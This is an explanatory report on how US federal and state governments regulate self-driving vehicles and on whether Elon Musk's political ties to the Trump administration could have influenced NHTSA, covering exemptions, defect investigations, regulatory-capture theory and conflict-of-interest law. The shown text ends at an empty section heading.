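# Political ties between technology executives and government and the regulation of self-driving vehicles

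## Who regulates self-driving vehicles in the United States

Government officials write the safety rules that self-driving vehicles must meet, decide where the vehicles may carry passengers, and can order repairs when something goes wrong. Some leaders of the companies that build these vehicles have political ties to those governments, as officeholders, advisers, donors or friends. The best-known case is Elon Musk, chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla. Musk spent more than $200 million on Donald Trump's return to the White House, according to the E&E News article *Musk wants to speed approval of self-driving cars. Is now his chance?* (Lee, 2024). Trump then made Musk co-chair of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that began work in January 2025.

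The effect that political ties could have depends on which decisions officials are free to make, and American law divides those decisions between the federal government and the states. The federal government regulates the vehicle, mainly through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the Department of Transportation that writes safety standards and can order recalls. The states regulate driving, including licenses, traffic law, insurance and paid passenger service.

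### Driver assistance and automated driving

Engineers and regulators describe driving technology on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, created by the standards body SAE International. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) gives examples for most of the levels. Level 0 covers warnings and momentary help such as automatic emergency braking. A Level 1 car can hold its lane or its distance from the car ahead. A Level 2 car does both at once while the human watches the road. At Level 3, the system drives alone in limited conditions, such as a traffic jam, and the human must take over when those conditions end. Level 4 needs no human within its permitted area. Level 5 would work anywhere, but no company sells a car with this technology.

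For regulators, the important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 3. Systems up to Level 2 are driver-assistance systems, which may steer and brake but require a human to supervise. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is one, despite its name. From Level 3 upward, NHTSA calls the technology an automated driving system, which does all the driving within set conditions. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs one at Level 4. By early 2026, Level 4 taxis were carrying passengers in parts of Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Phoenix.

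A driver-assistance system leaves a licensed person in the driver's seat, so someone can be fined under ordinary traffic law and the car needs a steering wheel and pedals. A Level 4 automated driving system needs neither a driver nor those controls, but existing law was written for cars with both. If a company stops requiring supervision, a software update can move the same car from the first category to the second.

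### The 1966 act and self-certification

Federal vehicle regulation dates from 1966, when Congress responded to the rise in road deaths through the 1950s and 1960s by passing the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act and a companion law on highway safety. The agencies that those laws created were merged and moved several times before Congress set up NHTSA in its present form in 1970. The vehicle act, now chapter 301 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, is still the basis of NHTSA's authority over self-driving cars.

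The act prohibits making for sale, selling or importing a new vehicle unless it meets every applicable federal safety standard and carries a certificate of compliance (49 U.S.C. 30112). These Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) set minimum performance requirements for equipment such as brakes, mirrors, seat belts and airbags. In December 2024, NHTSA estimated that technologies associated with the standards had saved 865,706 lives between 1968 and 2019.

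Under a system called self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle complies with federal safety standards and fixes a permanent label to it. Section 30115 of the U.S. Code forbids a company to certify a vehicle if reasonable care would have given it reason to know that the certificate was false or misleading in a material respect. In the European Union, by contrast, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it.

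Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a car can reach its buyer in the United States without any federal official having approved it. NHTSA runs compliance tests, but NHTSA (2020) restated a long-held position that the test procedures in the standards govern the agency's testing, and that a manufacturer may certify a vehicle even if its design makes those tests impossible to run. This position matters for cars built without a brake pedal, because a tester cannot carry out a procedure that requires pressing one.

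NHTSA describes the standards as covering a relatively small part of the vehicle. Everything else, including software, falls under one general requirement, that the vehicle must not present an unreasonable risk to safety. No federal standard measures how well an automated driving system drives. In 2020 NHTSA asked for comments on a framework for judging that, and in March 2026 it was still analyzing them. For now, federal regulators mostly control driving quality after the vehicles are on the road.

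### What NHTSA can do

Writing standards is the slowest of NHTSA's three main powers. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the process. NHTSA may start on its own initiative, on an order from Congress, or on a petition from a company or a safety group. It may publish an early notice asking for views. It must then publish a proposed rule and take and consider public comments. If it changes the proposal in ways the public could not have foreseen, it must hold a second round of comments. The final rule takes effect at least 30 days after publication. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered 22 rules from NHTSA. By 2022, the agency had issued six of them, all late.

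NHTSA has taken up eleven rulemakings on automated vehicles since 2018. By March 2026 it had finished one, a 2022 rule that adapted the crash-protection standards to vehicles with automated driving systems. Several of the others concern standards written for vehicles with a driver. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) gives the example of the lighting standard, which refers to the driver's position and has a test procedure in which someone operates manual controls. NHTSA says it plans to change those parts while keeping the level of safety the same.

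An exemption is quicker, at least on paper. Section 30113 of the U.S. Code allows the secretary of transportation to excuse a limited number of vehicles from a standard for a limited time (2,500 a year on most grounds). The secretary must find that the exemption serves the public interest and that one of four grounds applies:

- compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply;
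- the exemption would help develop or field-test a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard;
- it would do the same for a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering safety;
- the standard would keep off the market a vehicle at least as safe overall as those that comply.

The secretary must invite comment on the application and publish the reasons for any grant. The secretary can grant permission "on terms the Secretary considers appropriate", so officials can attach conditions. A shorter provision, section 30114, covers vehicles for research and demonstrations and includes neither the four grounds nor the cap.

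NHTSA's power to investigate defects covers every vehicle, exempt or not. The agency hears of problems from owners, dealers, police and manufacturers, and chooses which to pursue. An investigation generally takes 4 to 18 months. If the evidence points to a safety defect, section 30118 of the U.S. Code requires the secretary of transportation to notify the manufacturer of an initial decision, publish it, and let the manufacturer and any other interested person argue against it before making the decision final and ordering a recall. Most cases never go that far, because a manufacturer that decides in good faith that its vehicle has a safety defect must report it and notify owners even without an order. For a self-driving car, the repair may be an over-the-air software update.

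The National Transportation Safety Board also investigates crashes, including some with self-driving cars. It can only recommend changes to NHTSA.

### What the states control

States license drivers, write and enforce traffic law, inspect vehicles, and set the rules on insurance and liability. Federal law limits them in one area, vehicle performance standards. Where a federal safety standard is in force, section 30103 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code allows a state to keep its own standard on the same aspect of performance only if the two are identical, so a state cannot, for example, set a different standard for brakes. Lawyers call this preemption.

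The limit on state rules applies only to aspects of a vehicle that a federal standard covers, and no federal standard covers how well software drives. By February 2026, 43 states had passed some law on automated vehicles. These laws differ on whether a company needs a permit, whether a backup driver must be on board, and whether commercial service is legal at all. MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* (2026) counted 26 states that allowed full deployment as of April. The federal government has mainly offered advice. Between 2016 and 2020 it published four guidance documents on automated vehicles, three of which included suggestions for states.

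Courts also have a role, because complying with a federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability. An injured passenger can still sue the maker of a car that met every standard.

### From the factory to a paying passenger

If a company builds a driverless taxi and wants to charge fares in several cities, officials can use their own judgment at these points in the process.

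1. Before launch, Washington's say depends largely on the cabin. If the taxi keeps its steering wheel and pedals, the company can certify it and go ahead with no federal decision at all. Most Level 4 services have done this. What remains to officials is the reading of their own standards, should they doubt that a design complies.

2. A taxi without those controls, like Tesla's Cybercab, may run into standards that presuppose a driver. The company can try to design around them, wait for NHTSA to rewrite them, or ask for an exemption. Officials choose which standards to rewrite and in what order. They also judge whether an exemption is in the public interest, and on what conditions.

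3. Road tests come under both levels of government. A manufacturer that had already sold certified vehicles in the United States by December 2015 may test noncomplying ones on public roads without asking NHTSA, provided it does not sell them afterward. A newer company needs an exemption, which officials may refuse. The state may separately require a permit or a backup driver.

4. Driverless operation needs the state's consent. In a state with a permit system, officials weigh the company's evidence and can suspend the permit later. Elsewhere the legislature has settled the matter in advance, and a company that meets the listed conditions can start.

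5. Charging fares may take another approval. In California the Department of Motor Vehicles permits the vehicle to operate, and the Public Utilities Commission separately permits the passenger service. Each body makes its own judgment.

6. Once the taxis are running, NHTSA decides which crashes companies must report, under an order known as the Standing General Order. Its staff then decide whether the reports justify an investigation, how much to ask of the company, and how long to keep the file open.

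7. If the investigation finds a problem, officials judge whether it amounts to a safety defect and, where the company has already recalled the vehicles, whether the repair is good enough to close the case. A manufacturer can also ask the secretary to find a defect inconsequential to safety and so release it from the duty to notify and repair.

Under the statute, the secretary *may* grant an exemption and *may* make a final decision that a defect exists. After that decision, the secretary *shall* order the manufacturer to notify owners and fix the vehicles. Anyone hoping to spare a company a recall would therefore have to act before the final decision, while staff are still deciding which investigations to open and what to conclude.

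These choices also differ in how much of a public record they leave. A proposed rule draws comments, a granted exemption comes with published reasons, and an initial finding of a defect appears in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. Section 30118 requires no such notice when officials never open an investigation, so outsiders have much less evidence to search for signs of influence. This makes influence hard to study for taxis with ordinary controls, because nearly all federal discretion over them comes after launch.

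### Who can direct the agency

The president appoints NHTSA's administrator, with the Senate's consent, and can remove that person at will, since the agency is not an independent commission. The Senate confirmed the current administrator, Jonathan Morrison, on September 18, 2025. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also reviews NHTSA's significant rules before the agency can publish them. According to *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable, the office received NHTSA's proposal to adapt the brake standard to automated vehicles on May 6, 2026. A president can therefore influence a rule's timing or wording without giving the agency a public order.

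The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act formally gives nearly all its powers to the transportation secretary, who exercises them through the administrator of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The secretary can also set priorities for the whole department, as Sean Duffy did on April 24, 2025, when he announced a framework for automated vehicles built around safety, innovation and commercial deployment.

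Senators have their clearest leverage over an administrator before confirmation, when they can ask for commitments in exchange for their votes. Afterward, both chambers can hold hearings, demand reports and pass laws requiring the agency to write rules, though the agency has missed deadlines set by such laws.

Appropriators, the members of Congress who write the annual spending bills, can do more from year to year. For fiscal 2026 the administration requested $1.6 billion for NHTSA, 6.8 percent less than the year before, and Congress provided $23 million less than requested. In its report on the 2024 spending bill, the House Appropriations Committee also directed NHTSA to provide updates twice a year on its automated vehicle work, and urged it to modernize its rules in time to keep the country from ceding leadership to China and other competitors.

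## How a company leader's access could influence a regulator

The transportation secretary and officials at NHTSA have the power to grant exemptions, rewrite safety standards and close investigations, and the president and Congress can direct, fund or replace them. The head of a car company has none of these powers, so a political tie affects regulation only if it leads someone who does to decide something differently.

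### Kinds of tie

A company leader can influence a regulator most directly by holding public office. Someone inside the executive branch can help decide an agency's staffing, contracts and budget without working on any case about a particular company, and may see records that outsiders cannot. Conflict-of-interest law limits what such a person may work on, but it applies more clearly to a single case than to a broad cut to an agency's staff or budget.

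Outside advisers can only make recommendations. During Donald Trump's first term, Elon Musk and Travis Kalanick sat on his business council, the Strategic and Policy Forum, until both quit in 2017. Kalanick was chief executive at the time of the ride-hailing company Uber, which was developing self-driving cars. Their seats gave them meetings with the president and a chance to complain about rules, but no say over NHTSA's staff.

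Donations mostly reach elected politicians. American law caps what one person may give to a candidate, but anyone may give unlimited sums to a super PAC, a committee that can spend freely on elections but cannot contribute to candidates. A president who owes a victory partly to one donor may listen to that donor when choosing a transportation secretary or an NHTSA administrator. The Senate votes on both nominees, and Congress votes on the agency's budget and on any bill that would override state rules. A large donor can also threaten to fund a politician's challenger.

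Lobbying is the most ordinary route, and Musk's competitors use it as well. Lobbyists propose wording for bills, file comments on draft rules and meet the officials who write them. Lobbying is also the easiest route to trace, because federal law requires lobbyists to register and to report each quarter which issues they worked on and which agencies they contacted.

Influence through friendship leaves the least evidence. A chief executive who can telephone the president might affect whom the president appoints or which complaints he passes on to the secretary, and no register would list the call. Even if nobody asks for anything, an official who knows that the president likes a company's leader could decide that an investigation is not worth the trouble.

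### Theories of regulatory capture

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the University of Chicago economist George Stigler, is the best-known account of how companies influence regulators. Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can give companies things they could not easily get from a market, such as subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on rival products and fixed prices. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can supply both. Each company has enough at stake to seek these benefits, while the cost to each member of the public is usually too small to notice.

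One of Stigler's tests compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits varied widely, and trucks competed with railroads. Stigler found higher limits where farmers used more trucks and where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

Political scientists described a similar exchange as an "iron triangle" between a congressional committee, an agency and an industry. The committee protects the agency's budget, the agency makes decisions that suit the industry, and the industry gives the committee's members campaign money and support at home. The triangle lasts as long as all three gain from it and outsiders pay little attention. Crashes involving self-driving cars attract a lot of attention, so an iron triangle may be a poor model of how the cars are regulated.

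In a 1983 article, the political scientist Barry Weingast and Mark Moran examined why Congress had attacked the Federal Trade Commission in 1979 and 1980 for overreaching. They traced the clash to the Senate subcommittee overseeing the commission, where members who had encouraged an active commission had left and their successors wanted less activity. Many observers had thought instead that the commission had slipped out of Congress's control. Weingast and Moran argued that politicians who control budgets and appointments seldom have to give orders, because officials learn what those politicians want and adjust. A lack of hearings or instructions is therefore weak evidence that politicians lack control of an agency.

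If Weingast and Moran were right, an outsider could influence NHTSA without leaving a record. This would also make an accusation of influence very hard to disprove, because a critic could cite either an order or the absence of one as evidence.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by the Harvard professors Carpenter and Moss, sets a stricter standard. Carpenter and Moss complain that most people who allege capture never try to establish a clear causal claim. They define capture as regulation turning consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to show that policy shifted, that the shift harmed the public, and that the industry intended it and helped to cause it.

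Intent is the easiest of these to show in Musk's case, because he has publicly said what he wants. Showing a shift in policy is harder, because it requires estimating what NHTSA would have done without him.

Harm to the public may be the hardest thing to show. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests judging the public interest by the laws Congress has passed. For NHTSA that means the 1966 vehicle safety act, whose stated purpose is to reduce crashes and the deaths and injuries they cause. Makers of self-driving cars say their vehicles will crash less than human drivers do, so a rule that lets them onto the road sooner could serve the act's purpose. Critics say a premature launch would kill people. Until there is enough crash data to settle the matter, the two sides can disagree about whether a lenient decision did any harm.

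Carpenter also treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong. In the conclusion to the 2014 volume, Moss and Carpenter argue that the evidence has become hard to reconcile with the older account, in which established companies always buy regulators and use them to keep out rivals. They use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which an industry weakens the rules that bind it. This is closer to what critics fear at NHTSA, since the makers of self-driving cars mostly want old requirements removed.

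The term "regulatory capture" only partly fits Musk's case. It describes a regulator that serves an industry, but many of Musk's critics worry that officials will favor one company, Tesla, possibly at the expense of Waymo and other competitors. A claim that officials loosened a rule for all self-driving cars needs different evidence from a claim that they favored Tesla.

### Three explanations for lenient treatment

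If NHTSA closes an investigation into Tesla without a recall, officials may have been lenient because of Musk's ties to the president. Alternatively, they may have treated Tesla as they would any carmaker under this administration, because the administration's leaders think the government regulates too much. Or the case may have weakened during a long delay at an overworked agency.

Trump's belief in deregulation predates Musk's donations. His first administration wrote three of the government's four guidance documents on automated vehicles, and they relied heavily on voluntary cooperation by companies. In an article about Musk's conflicts of interest, The New York Times (2025) reported that many changes at federal agencies reflected the priorities of Trump, who had long complained about aggressive regulation, as many in business do.

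Slowness is another plausible explanation, since NHTSA was missing deadlines set by Congress long before Musk entered politics. However, a backlog helps a company under investigation but delays one waiting for an exemption. If NHTSA were slow to order recalls and quick to grant permissions, slowness alone could not explain the difference.

The three explanations lead to different expectations.

| Where to look | If influence explains it | If deregulatory belief explains it | If slowness explains it |
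|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla compared with Waymo and other rivals | Tesla does better in similar cases | All companies get similar relief | All companies wait, for permissions as well as penalties |
| Timing | Treatment of Tesla worsens when Musk and Trump quarrel and improves when they reconcile | Treatment changes in January 2025 and stays changed | Delays resemble those before 2025 |
| Other industries | Relief is concentrated where Musk has a business | Relief extends to industries where Musk has none | Delays track staffing and workload |
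| Internal records | Staff change a recommendation after hearing from Musk or the White House | Officials cite a general policy | Files show cases waiting for someone to work on them |

Comparing companies is probably the best of these tests, because it uses public decisions. It works badly for general rules, because a rule can be worded the same for everyone and still help mostly one company. For example, a change to crash reporting for driver-assistance systems might help the company with the most such cars on the road. In such a case, an investigator would need to know who asked for the change and whether officials knew whom it would benefit.

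The explanations can also overlap. Donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, so Musk could get what he wants from a president he helped to elect without changing that president's mind. His money would then have affected policy through the election, even if no official ever did him a favor. An agency's slowness may also be a result of political influence, if someone caused it by cutting the agency's staff.

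### Musk and Trump, 2024 to 2026

Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024. *Calculating Risk* (2025), a memorandum by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that he gave more than a quarter of a billion dollars in 2024 to help Trump and other Republicans. His super PAC, America PAC, sent people to knock on voters' doors.

On October 23, 2024, two weeks before the election, Musk said on a Tesla earnings call that the United States should have a federal approval process for autonomous vehicles. He said he would try to help establish such a process, for all companies and not only Tesla, if Trump created a department of government efficiency. A company can already certify its own car without anyone's approval, so a federal process would help Tesla mainly if it replaced the separate permissions that some states require.

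Trump announced on November 12, 2024, that Musk would lead the new body, DOGE, with the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy, who left before it had done much. Fortune (2024) reported that many people feared Musk would use the position to help his own companies or harm their competitors. Trump created DOGE by executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

Musk joined the government as a special government employee, a temporary official who may serve no more than 130 days in a year. In February 2025, a White House official told a federal court in a written declaration that Musk had "no actual or formal authority to make government decisions himself" and could only advise the president and pass on his directives. The Senate aides thought that he arguably held more power than any member of the cabinet. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an adviser without formal authority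 can still cause officials to make a decision, and his part in it is difficult to prove afterward.

In June 2025, Senator Warren's office published a list of 130 actions during Musk's time in government. The first entries are the display of Tesla cars on the White House lawn and the commerce secretary's advice to television viewers to "buy Tesla". These public signs of favor show how close Musk was to the administration, but neither changed a rule Tesla has to follow.

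In February 2025, Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, told Fortune (2025) that the agency's investigations into Tesla "will all be gone". According to the article, the crash investigations, a criminal inquiry into Tesla's claims about self-driving, and the order that makes companies report crashes were all at risk.

In May 2025 Musk said he would cut back his political spending, and at the end of the month he left the government. Scribner (2026), in *Trump backs Elon Musk in latest MAGA breakup*, dates his open feud with Trump to June 5, when the two men fought over Trump's spending bill and Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. The threat concerned contracts, not vehicle safety, but it suggests that the president was willing to use the government's dealings with a company to punish its owner.

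In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query, an inquiry into how a company met a legal duty, over whether Tesla had reported crashes too late. ConsumerAffairs' *Tesla faces new federal probe into delayed accident reporting* described this as the first safety investigation of Tesla since Trump's return, and suggested that Musk's quarrel with Trump might have ended investors' hopes of easier treatment. Cummings's prediction had not come true, at least not in full. The scrutiny began after Musk lost favor, which is consistent with political influence, but the agency may also have been doing its job, since Tesla's late reports would have been a problem under any president. One case is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

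The feud between Musk and Trump was also short. They shook hands in public that September, less than four months after it began. Most defect investigations take longer than that, so few could have opened and closed during the feud.

Musk spent more than $276 million between July and early October 2026 to preserve the Republican majorities in Congress, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026), an Associated Press story. Of this, $158 million went to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Republican Senate candidates, and $76 million to America PAC. On October 8, Trump presented Musk with the National Medal of Science. By the end of the campaign, Musk's total for the election cycle had reached $486 million, nearly $200 million more than he gave for 2024, according to Bloomberg figures in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record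 $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026).

Democrats won control of Congress anyway in November 2026. Musk said on November 18 that he felt "pretty foolish" about the money and was not a blind follower of Republican policy. He had reportedly accompanied Trump to China that week. Trump told NBC News the next day, "He's a friend of mine."

The election may matter more than the friendship to the question of influence. Two Arizona Democrats, Senator Ruben Gallego and Representative Yassamin Ansari, have suggested that Congress could investigate Musk after their party takes control in January 2027. A congressional committee can subpoena emails, calendars and draft recommendations, records that could show whether anyone at NHTSA changed a decision after hearing from Musk or the White House.

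### Tesla's stake in self-driving rules

Tesla currently earns little from self-driving software for a company of its size. Its 2024 annual report, the first to give a separate figure, recorded $596 million in revenue from Full Self-Driving, less than one percent of that year's sales. The Senate aides cited industry estimates that the share of Tesla customers who take the software fell from 53 percent in 2019 to about 2 percent in 2024, but the two numbers do not measure the same thing, because the later one comes from an article about how many drivers subscribed after a free trial.

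The larger stake is investors' expectations. Musk said in 2022 that Tesla would be very valuable if it solved self-driving and nearly worthless if it did not. He also has a personal interest in the result. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan that could give him about $1 trillion in stock over ten years if the company reaches a series of targets, including a million robotaxis in commercial service and ten million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving. Tesla would need permission from many states to operate that many driverless taxis, unless Congress overrode their rules. A recall or a forced software change could set back both targets.

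### The Senate minority's estimate of avoided liabilities

The Democratic aides' memorandum, dated April 27, 2025, is the most detailed attempt to estimate how much money Musk could gain from weaker enforcement. The aides worked for the minority on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose senior Democrat was Richard Blumenthal. Using public records and news reports, they found at least 65 federal actions against Musk or his companies, involving 11 agencies, that were open or not confirmed as closed around January 20, 2025. For 40 of these, they identified the law the alleged conduct might have broken and estimated the potential penalty from the available facts. These estimates totaled $2.37 billion.

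Three items make up about four-fifths of the sum. The largest, at $1.19 billion, concerns Tesla's statements about Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which the Justice Department had been investigating since about 2021. Federal law allows a criminal fine of up to twice the gross gain from an offense, so the aides doubled Tesla's 2024 revenue from Full Self-Driving:

2 × $596 million = $1.192 billion

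Another $462 million comes from a lawsuit over racial harassment at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California. The aides calculated that figure by multiplying an estimated 1,540 Black workers by a legal maximum of $300,000 each. A further $281 million concerns Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and is almost entirely money the company had raised from investors.

The Tesla fine is the only large item that bears on self-driving, and it is a rough guess. The estimate counts all of a year's sales as the proceeds of false statements, though some customers presumably knew what they were buying. But it leaves out sales before 2024, because Tesla had published no figures for them. It also assumes a conviction, though prosecutors had brought no charges. The aides had a precedent for the size of the fine in Toyota's 2014 agreement to pay $1.2 billion after admitting that it had misled customers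 about safety problems.

The aides call their total "credible" and "conservative", which is hard to reconcile with their heavy reliance on legal maximums. They acknowledge that they did not judge how any case was likely to end. They also counted some matters whose status they did not know, including a securities inquiry into Tesla's solar panels that journalists had reported in 2021. The subtotal for the Justice Department is about $9 million lower than the sum of its two parts, an error too small to matter. The $2.37 billion is best read as an approximate upper limit on the penalties in the cases the aides could estimate, not as the amount Musk saved.

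The estimate's main gap on vehicle safety is that it assigns no dollar value to any NHTSA case. The agency had eight open investigations into Tesla at the time, covering issues from unexpected braking to collisions involving Full Self-Driving, one of which killed a pedestrian. The aides left them out because they could not predict whether any would lead to a recall, or what a recall would cost. The total therefore excludes the decisions where Musk's ties might matter most to self-driving cars.

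In early February 2025, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said that Musk would excuse himself if he came across a conflict of interest and that he had followed all applicable laws. This left Musk to decide whether to step aside, as Fortune (2025) reported. Leavitt spoke more than two months before the memorandum appeared, so she was not responding to its figures. The aides wrote that they had seen no sign of a financial disclosure form, a recusal or a waiver, and that Musk's companies had not satisfactorily answered the subcommittee's questions about conflicts.

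By the time the memorandum appeared, at least two of the matters in it had ended. The Labor Department had stopped reviewing hiring and employment practices at Tesla's Fremont factory after Trump revoked the order behind such reviews for all federal contractors. A general belief in deregulation would explain a change that covers every contractor. In February 2025, while Musk was working in the government, the Justice Department dropped a case that accused SpaceX, his rocket company, of refusing to hire refugees and people granted asylum. The case carried a possible penalty of $46 million, and the aides described its dismissal as unexplained. Either Musk's influence or the administration's views on immigration could account for it.

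## Appointments, job moves and conflict-of-interest law

The White House promised that Musk would step aside from conflicts of interest, which the law already required of him. Section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime for an official to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter while knowing that he has a financial interest in it. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, or a company that the official serves as an officer or director count as the official's own. The section covers the whole executive branch, explicitly including special government employees. Under a separate section, a willful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

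The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Ethics and Financial Conflicts of Interest* explains the main terms of the conflict-of-interest law. Participation is personal when the official has a direct and active role, and substantial when that role is significant to the matter. Giving advice can be enough. The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the official's interest. A White House adviser who urged NHTSA to close a defect investigation into a company he ran would probably break this law, even if he had no authority to close it himself.

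### What the law requires of an executive who joins the government

The government first decides what kind of employee an appointee will be. Musk was a special government employee, a temporary category. Its main advantage for a company leader is an exemption from section 209 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which bars ordinary federal employees from taking private pay for their government work. Musk could therefore keep his job and his pay at Tesla. His formal post was senior adviser to the president in the White House Office, not in DOGE.

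The newcomer then reports assets, debts and outside positions, usually within 30 days. Senior officials, including anyone the Senate confirms, file reports that the public can read. Others file confidential reports, which leave out details such as the value of each holding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *DOGE* (2026) that of 38,913 special government employees in 2023, 162 filed public reports and 30,334 filed confidential ones.

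The White House said in February 2025 that Musk would file a confidential financial disclosure report by the end of March (KNPR, 2025). Rogelberg (2025), in *White House confirms Elon Musk is a ‘special government employee’*, noted that this status could let him avoid disclosing his finances publicly. That mattered less for Tesla than for his private companies, because Tesla's securities filings show his stake. Outsiders could not learn which of his government tasks the ethics lawyers thought he should avoid.

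An ethics official reviews the appointee's financial disclosure report for conflicts of interest. The appointee can usually resolve a conflict by staying out of the matter (recusal) or selling the asset (divestment). Charles Wilson, the president of General Motors, sold his GM shares to become defense secretary in 1953.

Donaldson (2022), *Information about Ethics Obligations of Employees Entering Federal Service*, a memo by NHTSA's ethics official, warns job applicants that owning shares in companies developing autonomous vehicles could create a conflict of interest. An employee with more than a small holding must sell it or avoid work that affects the company, and must sell if that work is an essential part of the job. An NHTSA engineer who investigates Tesla would therefore have to sell any large holding of Tesla shares. According to KNPR, Musk did not have to sell anything and only had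 to recuse himself when necessary. The same criminal statute applied to him and to NHTSA employees, but an adviser with loosely defined duties can promise to avoid a subject instead of selling shares.

The remaining option is a waiver. The official must first disclose the interest in full. Whoever appointed the official must then decide in writing, before the official acts, that the interest is too small to affect the integrity of the official's work. That decision would be hard to justify for a man whose fortune depends heavily on Tesla. A looser test, whether the government's need for the person outweighs the conflict, applies only to special government employees on formal advisory committees. The public can request a copy of any waiver.

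GAO found that special government employees, such as Musk, face the same ban as other employees on working on matters that directly affect their finances. Some critics thought Musk's status gave him more freedom. Public Citizen's *Ethics Rules, or Lack Thereof, that Apply to "Special Government Employees"* argues that such employees may work on matters affecting their own interests as long as their whole industry is affected in the same way. GAO's account is more reliable because it is based on the statutes and regulations, while the consumer group relied on a training document from the National Institutes of Health.

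### What is known about Musk's compliance

Richard Painter, a former White House ethics lawyer, told Defense One (2025) that Musk might face prosecution if he failed to recuse himself, but doubted that an ethics lawyer was following Musk around to check. Don Fox, once the top lawyer at the Office of Government Ethics, told KNPR that Musk could "change hats by the hour as it suits him". The Office of Government Ethics leads the executive branch's ethics program, but each agency runs its own, and the White House has its own ethics staff.

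Officials described the scope of Musk's promised recusal differently. The Associated Press (2025) reported that press secretary Karoline Leavitt spoke of conflicts with "the contracts and the funding that DOGE is overseeing", wording that would not obviously cover a safety investigation. In a joint interview with Musk, Trump said more broadly that Musk would not be involved if there was a conflict.

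GAO spent more than a year trying to check the ethics records of DOGE staff. It asked the White House for their financial disclosures and proof of ethics training, and received neither. Its auditors also tried to reach Musk through Tesla by contacting the company's policy staff and then sending two letters. Someone signed for both letters, but nobody replied.

The Office of Government Ethics told GAO that it had contacted the White House in March and April 2025, after members of Congress asked about Musk and others at DOGE. The White House's ethics official replied that the office had improved its procedures. The Office of Government Ethics considered this reply sufficient and closed the matter. It had not reviewed any ethics program in the Executive Office of the President since 2023, and it said several earlier administrations had also declined such reviews.

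The same officials said that since January 2025 they had received no waivers from the White House or DOGE that required their review. This suggests that Musk had no waiver, but their answer may not cover every waiver, because the White House issued one in March 2025 to David Sacks, its adviser on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency.

Without a waiver, Musk could not legally have worked on any Tesla case. No public record shows that he worked on one or that he formally recused himself. The best evidence would be White House files, which the Presidential Records Act requires presidents to preserve. In April 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the act is unconstitutional, so those files may now be less well protected.

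Few officials face charges under section 208. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page by TRAC, a research group that compiles federal court records, showed two prosecutions in its running count for fiscal 2026. The federal prosecutors who bring these cases work for the Justice Department, whose head the president can dismiss.

### Where the law leaves gaps

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) limits the term "particular matter" to decisions focused on specific people or on "a discrete and identifiable class of persons". The term excludes broad policy choices that affect a large and diverse group. The definition applies to self-driving vehicles roughly as follows.

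| What an official who runs a carmaker might do | Does section 208 forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Urge NHTSA to close a defect investigation into the company | Yes |
| Recommend an exemption for one of its vehicles | Yes |
| Help rewrite a safety standard for vehicles without a driver | Probably, since few companies make them |
| Recommend closing the NHTSA office that oversees automated vehicles | Unclear; the effect on the company may not be direct and predictable |
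| Recommend staff cuts at every federal agency | Probably not |
| Ask the president for any of these after leaving government | No |

Broad staff cuts are the most important gap in section 208 for Musk's case, because cutting staff was DOGE's job. An official could comply fully with the law and still help weaken the agency that investigates his company, as long as the cuts applied widely enough.

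An exception in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) lets an official help decide whether to hire a current employee of a publicly traded company in which the official owns shares. It covers only conflicts that come from owning the shares or belonging to the company's pension plan, so it would not fully protect a chief executive, whose position also creates a conflict. But section 208 may not apply at all if he recommends someone from outside his company, such as a sympathetic lawyer to run NHTSA, because it is hard to show that an appointment has a direct and predictable effect on one carmaker.

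The president and vice president are not legally subject to the criminal conflict-of-interest laws, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *President and Vice President not Subject to 18 U.S.C. §§ 202-209* (1983). Trump could therefore decide a question about Tesla without breaking section 208, whatever he owed Musk.

While Musk held office, from January to May 2025, advising Trump on a Tesla case could have been a crime under section 208. Before and after that, he was a private citizen, and the law did not apply to what he told the president. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office complains that the investor Carl Icahn did not count as a government employee when he was a special adviser to Trump during Trump's first term, although Warren thinks he should have. Icahn's case suggests that a company leader who wants to influence a president, but not run any part of the government, may be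 better off without a government job.

### The rules on moving between NHTSA and industry

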